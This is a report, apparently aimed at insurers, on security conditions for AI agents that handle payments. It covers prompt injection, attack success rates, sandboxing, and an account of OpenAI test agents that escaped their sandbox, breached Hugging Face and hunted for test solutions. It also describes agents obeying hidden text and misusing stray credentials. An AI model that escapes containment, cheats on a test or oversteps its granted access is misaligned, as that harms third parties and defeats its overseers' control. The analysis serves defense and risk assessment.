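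The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), to support Article 15's cybersecurity rules. They released the draft for comment in May 2026, and it has no official status yet. It contains criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft defines indirect prompt injection but leaves conventional IT security to other standards. A token with excessive permissions in an unprotected file is largely a conventional problem, so an insurer that relied on this draft alone could miss the main fault at PocketOS.

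ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a broader standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It covers AI systems of all kinds and gives separate duties to developers and "system operators", who are roughly the deployers. The standard is voluntary, and its 2025 entry in the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no related directive or regulation.

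ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires operators to test a system before deploying it, limit its permissions to what it needs, and log what it does, but only recommends that they analyze those logs and watch for gradual changes in behavior. A wholesaler could therefore meet every requirement without anyone opening the logs, and nobody would notice that its agent had stopped checking delivery notes. ETSI also requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without specifying how many or how strong. It mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction.

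In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" in place of the usual term "artificial intelligence". The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and having a way to stop it quickly. They also advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems, as the accounts agent did with the spreadsheet.

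An insurer should be careful about borrowing the agencies' definitions. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count prompt injection as an instruction. So an agent that obeys a forged invoice does not cause a control incident, though one that uses a stray password may. This distinction helps when investigating why an agent misbehaved, but in an insurance policy it would leave out one of the most obvious ways for a thief to exploit an agent.

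NIST has other work on agents in progress. On November 9, 2026, it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a classification of attacks and defenses. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18. The agency also plans "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. The proposed overlays include some for single agents and groups of agents. These projects could give drafters a shared vocabulary and a set of controls to choose from, but they do not require deployers to do anything.

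OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has a top-ten list of risks for agents, including attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and poisoned memory. The list is voluntary and describes risks, so a drafter could use it to check a clause for gaps but would still have to decide which defenses to require. ETSI cites a different OWASP resource, the AI Exchange, as a reference for ten of its thirteen principles.

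ETSI, the US agencies and AIUC agree that a company should limit an agent's access, test its defenses before use, keep records, and be able to stop the agent and recover from an incident. AIUC's commercial interest is less of a concern on these points, since the public agencies recommend them too. They are also long-established security practices, so an insurer could reasonably require them now.

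There is less agreement on prompt injection and goal drift, the problems most specific to agents. Neither ETSI nor AIUC sets a pass mark, such as the largest share of test attacks that may succeed, so an insurer that wanted one would have to set its own.

### Dividing the duties

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that security guidance assign each party duties for the parts of the system it controls. Only the developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but it cannot see the password in the wholesaler's spreadsheet. The wholesaler can move the password, choose which model to use, and decide what the model is allowed to do.

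ETSI divides responsibilities between developers and operators in much the same way. Developers must provide security updates where possible and warn operators about threats they cannot fix. They should also share their test results and help operators prepare for changes to the model, for example through early access. Operators must test the system before deployment, with the developer's support. Both parties must limit the system's permissions.

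This arrangement depends on developers being willing to share what they know. A small wholesaler has little power to make a large AI company hand over its test results, and ETSI's standard only recommends that developers share them. A fair condition would let the wholesaler make up for missing information with tighter limits. For example, if it cannot find out how often the model obeys hidden text, it can restrict the agent so that obeying such text would have little effect.

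An insurance policy also binds only the insurer and the insured, so a condition in the wholesaler's policy cannot oblige the developer to do anything. The developer's duties would have to come from its contract with the wholesaler or from a statute.

A policy would be safer if it assigned each duty to whoever controls the relevant setting, so that whoever can change the agent's permissions has to keep them narrow. Role names such as "deployer" and "operator" are a poor basis for dividing the duties because organizations define them differently. The Frontier Model Forum defines a deployer as the party that serves an agent to users, so the wholesaler might count as a user. Under ETSI's definitions, a company that adapts an AI system for its own use can be both a developer and an operator.

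### Scaling the duties to the possible loss

The condition should require stronger defenses for an agent that pays invoices than for one that drafts a list of unpaid ones. AIUC suggests measures of a financial institution's exposure that could help set the required level of defense. They include the kinds of financial action an agent can start, the size and speed of its payments, the sensitivity of the records it can read, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake.

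An agent's speed is easy to overlook. The wholesaler's limit of $10,000 per payment does not limit the total. If the agent can make 20 payments an hour and nobody checks them until the end of an eight-hour day, it could send $1.6 million (20 × 8 × $10,000) before anyone noticed. A thief who knew the limit would ask for many payments just below it. A daily cap of $50,000 would reduce the possible loss by about 97 percent and might not inconvenience the business.

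An agent's access matters even if it cannot spend money. An agent with no access to the bank could still email every supplier's bank details to a stranger, and nobody can undo a leak. Such an agent would need strict limits on what it can read and where it can send messages. For an agent that can only read invoices and write a draft for a clerk, narrow access and a basic log could be enough. If the agent could add suppliers and pay them any amount, the insurer might require a person to confirm every new bank account by telephone.

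A company can also reduce the risk by making actions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour hold on deletions. A policy could let a deployer either require approval for a deletion or delay it for two days, since both give a person the chance to stop a mistake. Delaying a payment helps only if someone reviews the payment before it goes out.

AIUC advises against universal numerical thresholds for judging how important a system is. This advice is sensible for rules covering every bank in the world, but an insurer writing a policy for one wholesaler knows what the agent does and can set exact figures.

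### A clause for the accounts agent

The following clause is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any existing policy. A separate term would set out the consequences of a breach.

> 1. The agent may pay only suppliers on the approved list, using the bank details on that list, up to $10,000 per payment and $50,000 per day.
>
> 2. Whenever the agent is running, the company must ensure that:
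>
>    (a) the agent cannot change the approved list or its own limits, or use any password or token that it does not need for its task;
>
>    (b) the agent cannot make a payment outside paragraph 1 without an employee's approval, whatever an email or invoice contains;
>
>    (c) an employee compares a sample of payments with delivery notes every week, and pauses the agent if it has departed significantly from its instructions.
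>
> 3. The company complies with paragraph 2(b) if the payment system itself blocks such payments. It may instead use another measure that protects equally well.
>
> 4. The company must keep an execution record of every payment for one year. It must take reasonable steps to test these protections before the agent starts work and after any material change.

The clause has some ambiguous words and a gap. Hidden text could lead the agent to ignore a missing delivery note and pay a dishonest supplier already on the list. The payment would comply with paragraph 1, so the payment system would allow it, and only the weekly check might catch it.

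Several of the words could cause a dispute. The agent that unlocked the supplier's record arguably did "need" the administrator's password, since it could not finish the job without it. A list of permitted credentials would settle that. An employee who approves sixty payments in a minute has literally given "approval", but not in the sense the insurer intended. "Significantly" is vague too. The agent skipped one delivery note at first and all of them by Thursday, and it is unclear when the change became significant. The insurer could replace the word with a number, such as two unexplained payments in a weekly sample.

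"Reasonable steps" brings back the uncertainty of a general standard, but only for testing. The policy would also need to define "material change", which could mean a new model or merely a reworded instruction. These ambiguities also put the insurer at risk, because courts often interpret unclear policy wording in favor of the insured.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "equally well". After a year without losses, the wholesaler might call a filter that catches 99 percent of forged invoices equivalent to a payment system that blocks every unauthorized account. The insurer might disagree after the first theft. The simplest solution is for the wholesaler to describe its alternative to the insurer before using it, and for the insurer to accept or reject it in writing.

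## Resistance to prompt injection

The clause for the accounts agent requires the payment system to block a forged change of bank details, so it works even if the model treats the forgery as genuine. An insurer could instead require that the model never follow instructions hidden in an invoice, but no developer has been able to promise that, because of the way language models process text.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

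A language model receives the wholesaler's instructions and a supplier's invoice as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its response by repeatedly predicting the next token. Training makes the model likely to follow the wholesaler and ignore commands in the invoice, but unfamiliar wording can overcome this tendency.

Databases have a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a website field, such as a box for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving blanks for the data, which the database never treats as commands. In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent protection.

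Developers can also label outside text as data. According to David C, such labels, like training and filters, are attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology lacks. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid using a language model where they could not tolerate the remaining risk.

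It is also hard to prove that a defense always works. A filter can block a phrase that attackers have used before, but they can reword it in endless ways. Even after testing thousands of attacks, a developer may know little about whether the defense will stop a new one.

OpenAI has reached a similar view. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) puts more emphasis on limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. It says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. To catch them, a filter has to recognize a lie, often without the context it would need. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such tricks better than a person would, but says that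 using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

In August 2026, the NCSC issued newer, interim advice that formal guidance will replace. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC tells organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them.

### How testers measure resistance

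The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. Testers must first decide what counts as success. If the accounts agent accepts a false account number but the bank rejects the payment, the attack has manipulated the agent without stealing any money.

They must also decide what to count. Suppose testers try 200 attacks in each of ten scenarios and succeed ten times, always in the same scenario. They have succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 10% of scenarios. Both figures are correct, and a developer could publish either one.

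AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became an early standard. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making bank transfers, and includes 629 security cases in which outside text is meant to redirect the agent. Software checks whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack succeeded. At the time, the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

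Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the attacks have changed. But AgentDojo's practice of measuring usefulness alongside security is still important, because an agent that refuses to open any email would get a perfect security score but couldn't pay an invoice sent by email.

Public competitions test agents against attacks devised by many different people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a large competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's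 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Results for recent models

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for its own models and those of OpenAI and Google on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. All three companies have since released newer models. The table below also includes Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, and for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized by hugobowne in *Prompt Injection Robustness*.

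| Model | Test | Success rate with one attempt | Success rate with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) |
| GPT-5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 12.6% | 87.8% (100 attempts) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gray Swan benchmark | 12.5% | 92.0% (100 attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards on | 8% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, 19 scenarios | 0.1% | Near zero (100 attempts) |

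Anthropic's later models have mostly done well too. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding tests, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario, using adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic added that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

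OpenAI's two posts describe its defenses but don't give an overall success rate. They do give a rate for one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

Summaries of a system card can hide differences between tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the sibling of Fable 5, it highlighted the best result any model had achieved on Gray Swan's external benchmark. The Norwegian research institute Simula objected in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, which makes it better than one predecessor and worse than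 the other.

An insurer should not rank models by comparing figures from different tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% on the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark used only very strong attacks, whereas the competition's figure included all the participants' failed experiments. The two tests also used different scenarios and definitions of success.

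Results also depend on safeguards, since some tests measure the model alone and others include the filters a developer adds to its product. The accounts agent has its own instructions, tools and approvals, so its rate could be higher or lower than either figure. Published rates are useful to the wholesaler mainly for choosing between models tested with the same attacks under the same conditions.

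### How small risks add up

A low success rate for a single attempt can be misleading, because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the wholesaler would need to reduce the success rate to about 0.026% per attempt, or one in 3,900.

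The formula also shows why a policy must specify whether its rate is per attempt or per scenario. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, that chance is 0.41%.

Real attempts, however, are not independent. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts that a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would rise to 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios, but all 100 may fail in the hard ones. The formula overstates the risk because it applies the average rate to every scenario.

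The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures and may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. But failed attempts also give the company a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining a method. The wholesaler could, for example, block a sender after three suspicious invoices, which would stop that sender well before a fiftieth attempt.

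An insurer also risks many simultaneous losses, because its customers may use the same model. Suppose a thief sends one forged invoice to 1,000 insured companies, and each has a 0.5% chance of paying it. If the outcomes are independent, about five will probably pay. But if the companies have similar agents, an invoice that deceives one could deceive hundreds. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers, since one upstream failure can cause many claims at once.

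### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against a determined attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Some of the defenses were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. The defenses included special instructions, extra training and filters. For most of them, the original papers reported that attackers' success rates were near zero.

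The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers in a competition with prizes also beat all the defenses they faced. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed sets of attacks or attackers who did not adjust to the defense, so they provided little evidence of how well the defenses would hold up against adaptive attackers.

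This is strong evidence against accepting a filter based on its score on an old list of attacks. A filter can still stop less capable thieves, and many thieves will lack the skill or resources of these researchers. The researchers also did not test designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions.

Developers can use adaptive attacks to find weaknesses before thieves do. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The model could test each attack in a simulation and then improve it, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks the model had found and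 released that version to all Atlas users.

The wholesaler benefits from this work but can't repeat it, because a small company has neither OpenAI's computing power nor its access to the model's inner workings. The wholesaler has far more control over what happens after the model is deceived than over whether it is deceived.

### Separating the plan from the data

One way to use that control is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything from a stranger. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), works this way. It uses two models and ordinary software that enforces the rules between them. In the wholesaler's case, it would pay an invoice as follows:

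1. An employee asks the agent to pay the invoices that match the purchase records. The planning model sees this request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, finds the matching order, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot send money or email even if hidden text tells it to.
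3. The software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It labels the amount as coming from the invoice and the account number as coming from the approved list.
4. Before the program makes a payment, the software checks these labels against the company's rules. One rule could be that an account number must come from the approved list. If it came from the invoice, the software blocks the payment or asks an employee.

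Hidden text can still deceive the second model, but it cannot add a step to the program or change where the money goes. This protection does not depend on recognizing the attack, so it works just as well against new wording.

An attacker could still make the second model misread the data. If the model reads a $900 invoice as $9,000, the planned program could overpay a genuine supplier. The wholesaler would need another rule, such as requiring the amount to match the purchase order. CaMeL's guarantee also depends on someone writing the right rules and on the software enforcing them correctly.

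On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. It also used almost three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Paying invoices is repetitive, so the wholesaler might lose little by planning the steps in advance. Advance planning would work less well for an agent whose job is to "do whatever this customer's email asks", because the untrusted email determines the task.

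*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several simpler designs. In the most restrictive, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For example, a customer service agent could choose between "show order status" and "transfer to a person". This is very safe, but it leaves the agent little ability to handle unusual requests. In another pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no, so one malicious document cannot influence how the model reads the others.

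David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from another party, its powers should drop to that party's. The wholesaler would not let a stranger use its payment system, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to use it either.

### Breaking up the lethal trifecta

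Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data outside. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The wholesaler could break up the combination by dividing the accounts agent's work between two agents. One would read the invoices, with no access to company records and no way to send messages. It would pass only an invoice number and an amount to the other agent, which could use the purchase records and payment system but not open emails. The software between them would have to reject anything other than numbers, because free text would let the attacker's instructions reach the second agent.

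ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies a similar restriction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off certain tools. These restrictions are fixed, so they still apply when the model has been deceived. They also remove features, and OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode when OpenAI extended it to personal and small business accounts in June. He also quoted OpenAI's explanation that the mode tries to stop private data from leaving, but that malicious text in a file or stored page can still affect the accuracy of a response. A wholesaler using it to summarize invoices could therefore keep its data private and still receive a false summary.

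The trifecta is also too narrow a test for an agent that can spend money. An agent with no private data could still pay a thief, and an agent that cannot send messages could still delete a database. OpenAI looks more broadly for any connection between a source of untrusted text and a potentially dangerous action. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly groups changing a system's state with communicating with outsiders. An agent should not run without human supervision if it reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive systems or data, and can either change a system's state or communicate with outsiders.

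Under these broader tests, the wholesaler has to trace how each source can affect each action. An invoice may affect which purchase order the agent looks up, since a wrong lookup does little harm, but it should not affect which account receives the money. Many agents will need an employee's approval where a dangerous connection is unavoidable. A sandbox would reduce the harm from connections that the wholesaler overlooked.

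### Which minimum is defensible?

A maximum attack success rate is attractive to an insurer because it is a single number that applies to any design and can be lowered as models improve. On Gray Swan's tests, the success rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 to near zero for Mythos Preview in a few months. If that progress continues and holds up against new attacks, a strict rule about design could look like an unnecessary expense.

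But an attack success rate is too unreliable to be the only condition for an agent that can make payments or disclose private data. The same model can have very different rates in different tests, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that had excellent scores. Even an accurate rate of 0.5% is poor protection if a thief can make 200 attempts. The wholesaler also has little influence over the rate, which depends mainly on the developer.

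A design rule is a better minimum for these agents. It could require that text from outside the company never decide where money or private data goes unless a fixed check or an attentive employee approves the destination. An inspector can test compliance by assuming the model fully obeys an attacker and checking what it can do. If it still cannot pay an unapproved account, the deployment passes. Leung and colleagues support this priority, treating the lethal trifecta as a design flaw that calls for controls before insurance coverage.

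The NCSC similarly advises that any agent is "not ready for deployment" if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*). Some work may be best done without an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and other agencies, suggests considering less risky solutions for repetitive tasks. A wholesaler whose suppliers all send invoices in the same electronic format could match them with ordinary software, which would not follow an instruction in a comment field.

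The design rule leaves some risks for the model to handle, such as hidden text that leads it to ignore a missing delivery note. The wholesaler could bring this risk under the rule too by having the payment system check for the note. A fixed check is impractical for some judgments, such as whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is believable. For these, a maximum success rate for attacks is a reasonable second requirement.

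For an agent that can do serious harm, the insurer should therefore require both a good success rate and compliance with the design rule, and the success rate should never excuse breaking the rule. A good success rate alone could be enough for an agent that only drafts summaries for a clerk to check and has no access to private data or outside connections.

A usable limit would specify the test, the version of the deployment and the number of attempts per scenario, and would require adaptive attacks. It would apply to the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. For example, the insurer could require that attackers succeed in no more than 2% of scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The 2% is only an illustration, and the test would need enough scenarios to support it statistically, since a successful attack in just one of ten scenarios would put the rate at 10%.

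## Sandboxing and limits on what an agent may do

When a hidden instruction gets past the model, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and do. Engineers call the most harm an agent could cause its "blast radius". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing because companies give agents more access. A deployer can reduce the blast radius by isolating the agent's files and network, giving the agent its own identity with few permissions, capping its spending, requiring approval for some actions, and keeping backups out of its reach.

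### File and network isolation

File isolation limits an agent to certain folders, using the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). If an accounts agent can open only the invoice folder on a shared drive, it cannot read an administrator's password in an old spreadsheet elsewhere on the drive. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. It can also be given read-only access to a folder, or allowed to change files but not delete them.

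File isolation does not protect files inside the folder the agent is allowed to use. The boundary must also be in place before the agent opens anything. Anthropic fixed three flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust that project.

Network isolation limits which outside systems an agent can contact, so it is the main protection against data theft. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the connection or blocking access to the credential files would have helped.

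Data can still leave by a permitted route. An outside report to Anthropic described how a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's own Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic now rejects requests that use credentials other than the user's, and it treats each approved address as permission to use everything available there. The accounts agent has the same problem with email. Even if it can contact only the wholesaler's mail server, it can write to anyone unless the wholesaler also restricts the recipients.

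Isolating an agent can also hide its activity from its owner. Corporate security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators had to collect its logs afterwards. An insurer that requires both a sandbox and live monitoring should check that the two work together.

### Identity, permissions and spending limits

The accounts agent should have its own identity. Giving it a clerk's login would be easier, but the agent could then do everything the clerk can, the bank's records would not distinguish between them, and the wholesaler could not cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. The agent's credentials should also expire quickly, so that a thief who copies one has little time to use it. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a token with narrower powers for a single session. Quick expiry does not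 stop a deceived agent from making a payment, which takes only a few seconds, while its token is still valid.

Least privilege means giving that identity only the permissions its task requires. It prevents destruction particularly well, because an agent that can only read the purchase records cannot delete them, even if it receives an email with instructions to do so. The token at PocketOS, which could delete live data, broke this rule. The Frontier Model Forum suggests going further by granting a permission only when a step needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards, though it warns that this is awkward for recurring work. Least privilege cannot prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs, such as the accounts agent's permission to pay people.

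Spending and rate limits reduce that remaining risk. They belong in the bank's system or the payment software, because an instruction to the model doesn't enforce a limit. They restrict the size of a theft but don't prevent it, and the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices. A cap of $50,000 a day allows a loss of $250,000 if the fraud continues for five working days. A limit on the number of emails does little against a leak, because one email may be enough to expose the data.

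### Human approval and backups

A person can stop an action that every automatic limit would allow, such as a large payment to a real supplier for goods that never arrived. This protection depends on the person's attention. Claude Code originally asked its users before changing files, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and gave each one less attention as the number grew.

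Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted it more often, so some had probably changed how they supervised it. Still, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns that constant requests can cause "approval fatigue" and proposes sandboxing to reduce the number of requests. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can work freely in the user's project folder but has no network access by default.

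This change reduced the number of requests by 84%. A clerk who had 50 requests a day would have eight, and more time to read each one. The figure measures interruptions, not losses, so it does not show that users caught more mistakes. Anthropic has since added a mode in which another model reviews the agent's actions. The reviewer stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because roughly one overreaching action in six still gets through, Anthropic treats the reviewer as an addition to the sandbox, not a replacement.

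An approver must also understand the request. Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary partly because office workers cannot be expected to judge computer commands. The wholesaler's clerk can judge a payment if the screen shows the supplier, the account and the purchase order. Those details should come directly from the company's records, since a deceived agent could write a misleading summary. A fitness condition should require approval only for the few actions that need it, because a clerk who has to approve every payment could become less careful with the dangerous ones.

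Backups let a company recover data that an agent destroys despite the other limits. The agent must not have permission to change or delete them, or one mistake could destroy both the records and the copies. Backups cannot bring back stolen money or make leaked data private again. If an agent has been corrupting records for weeks, last night's backup will contain the same errors, so the company also needs older copies. It should practice restoring them.

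### The largest possible loss from the accounts agent

Suppose hidden text in an invoice gives an attacker complete control of the accounts agent. The wholesaler has $3 million in the bank and, as in the earlier example, the agent makes up to 20 payments an hour for eight hours before anyone checks. The figures below are illustrative, and each row keeps the limits from the rows above it.

| Limit added | Largest loss in one day |
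|---|---|
| None: the agent has a clerk's full access to the bank | $3,000,000 |
| $10,000 per payment | $1,600,000 |
| $50,000 per day | $50,000 |
| Payments only to suppliers on the approved list | $50,000, but only if a listed supplier is dishonest |
| Each payment must match an open purchase order | $15,000, the most that any one supplier has on order |

The attack on the model succeeds in every row, but the largest loss falls by 99.5%. Most of the reduction comes from the two caps. The last two limits matter because they prevent payments to strangers.

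Human approval can undo some of this protection. If one clerk can approve a payment of any size, an attacker who gets the agent to send the clerk a convincing request could again take up to $3 million. The wholesaler could require a second person to approve any payment above $50,000.

Restricting the agent's access also reduces the other losses. With access to the whole shared drive and an open network, the agent could send every file to a stranger. If it can read only invoices and purchase records, and can email only known suppliers, the worst it can leak is one supplier's details to another. It cannot delete the purchase records if it has no permission to change them.

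These figures assume the limits hold. The daily cap, the approved list and the purchase order check might all be settings in the same payment program. An agent that found the program's administrator password could change all three. Only the $10,000 limit per payment would remain, and the largest loss would return to $1.6 million. A daily cap set at the bank, under a login the agent cannot use, would still apply. For each serious loss, the fitness condition should therefore require at least one limit that does not depend on the same password or software as the others.

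### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of sandboxed agents while using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents used previously unknown flaws in supporting software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

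Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. In a later technical report, OpenAI added that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

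OpenAI had lowered its safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the test without its products' usual instructions, their filters for dangerous hacking, or the automatic review of risky actions. Its monitors for the models' written reasoning were not running either. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

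Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using language models to sort its security alerts, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 19, an alert about unusual credential activity led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to the intrusion.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

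Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes experts who disagreed about how unusual this was. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, called the testing "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. California sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

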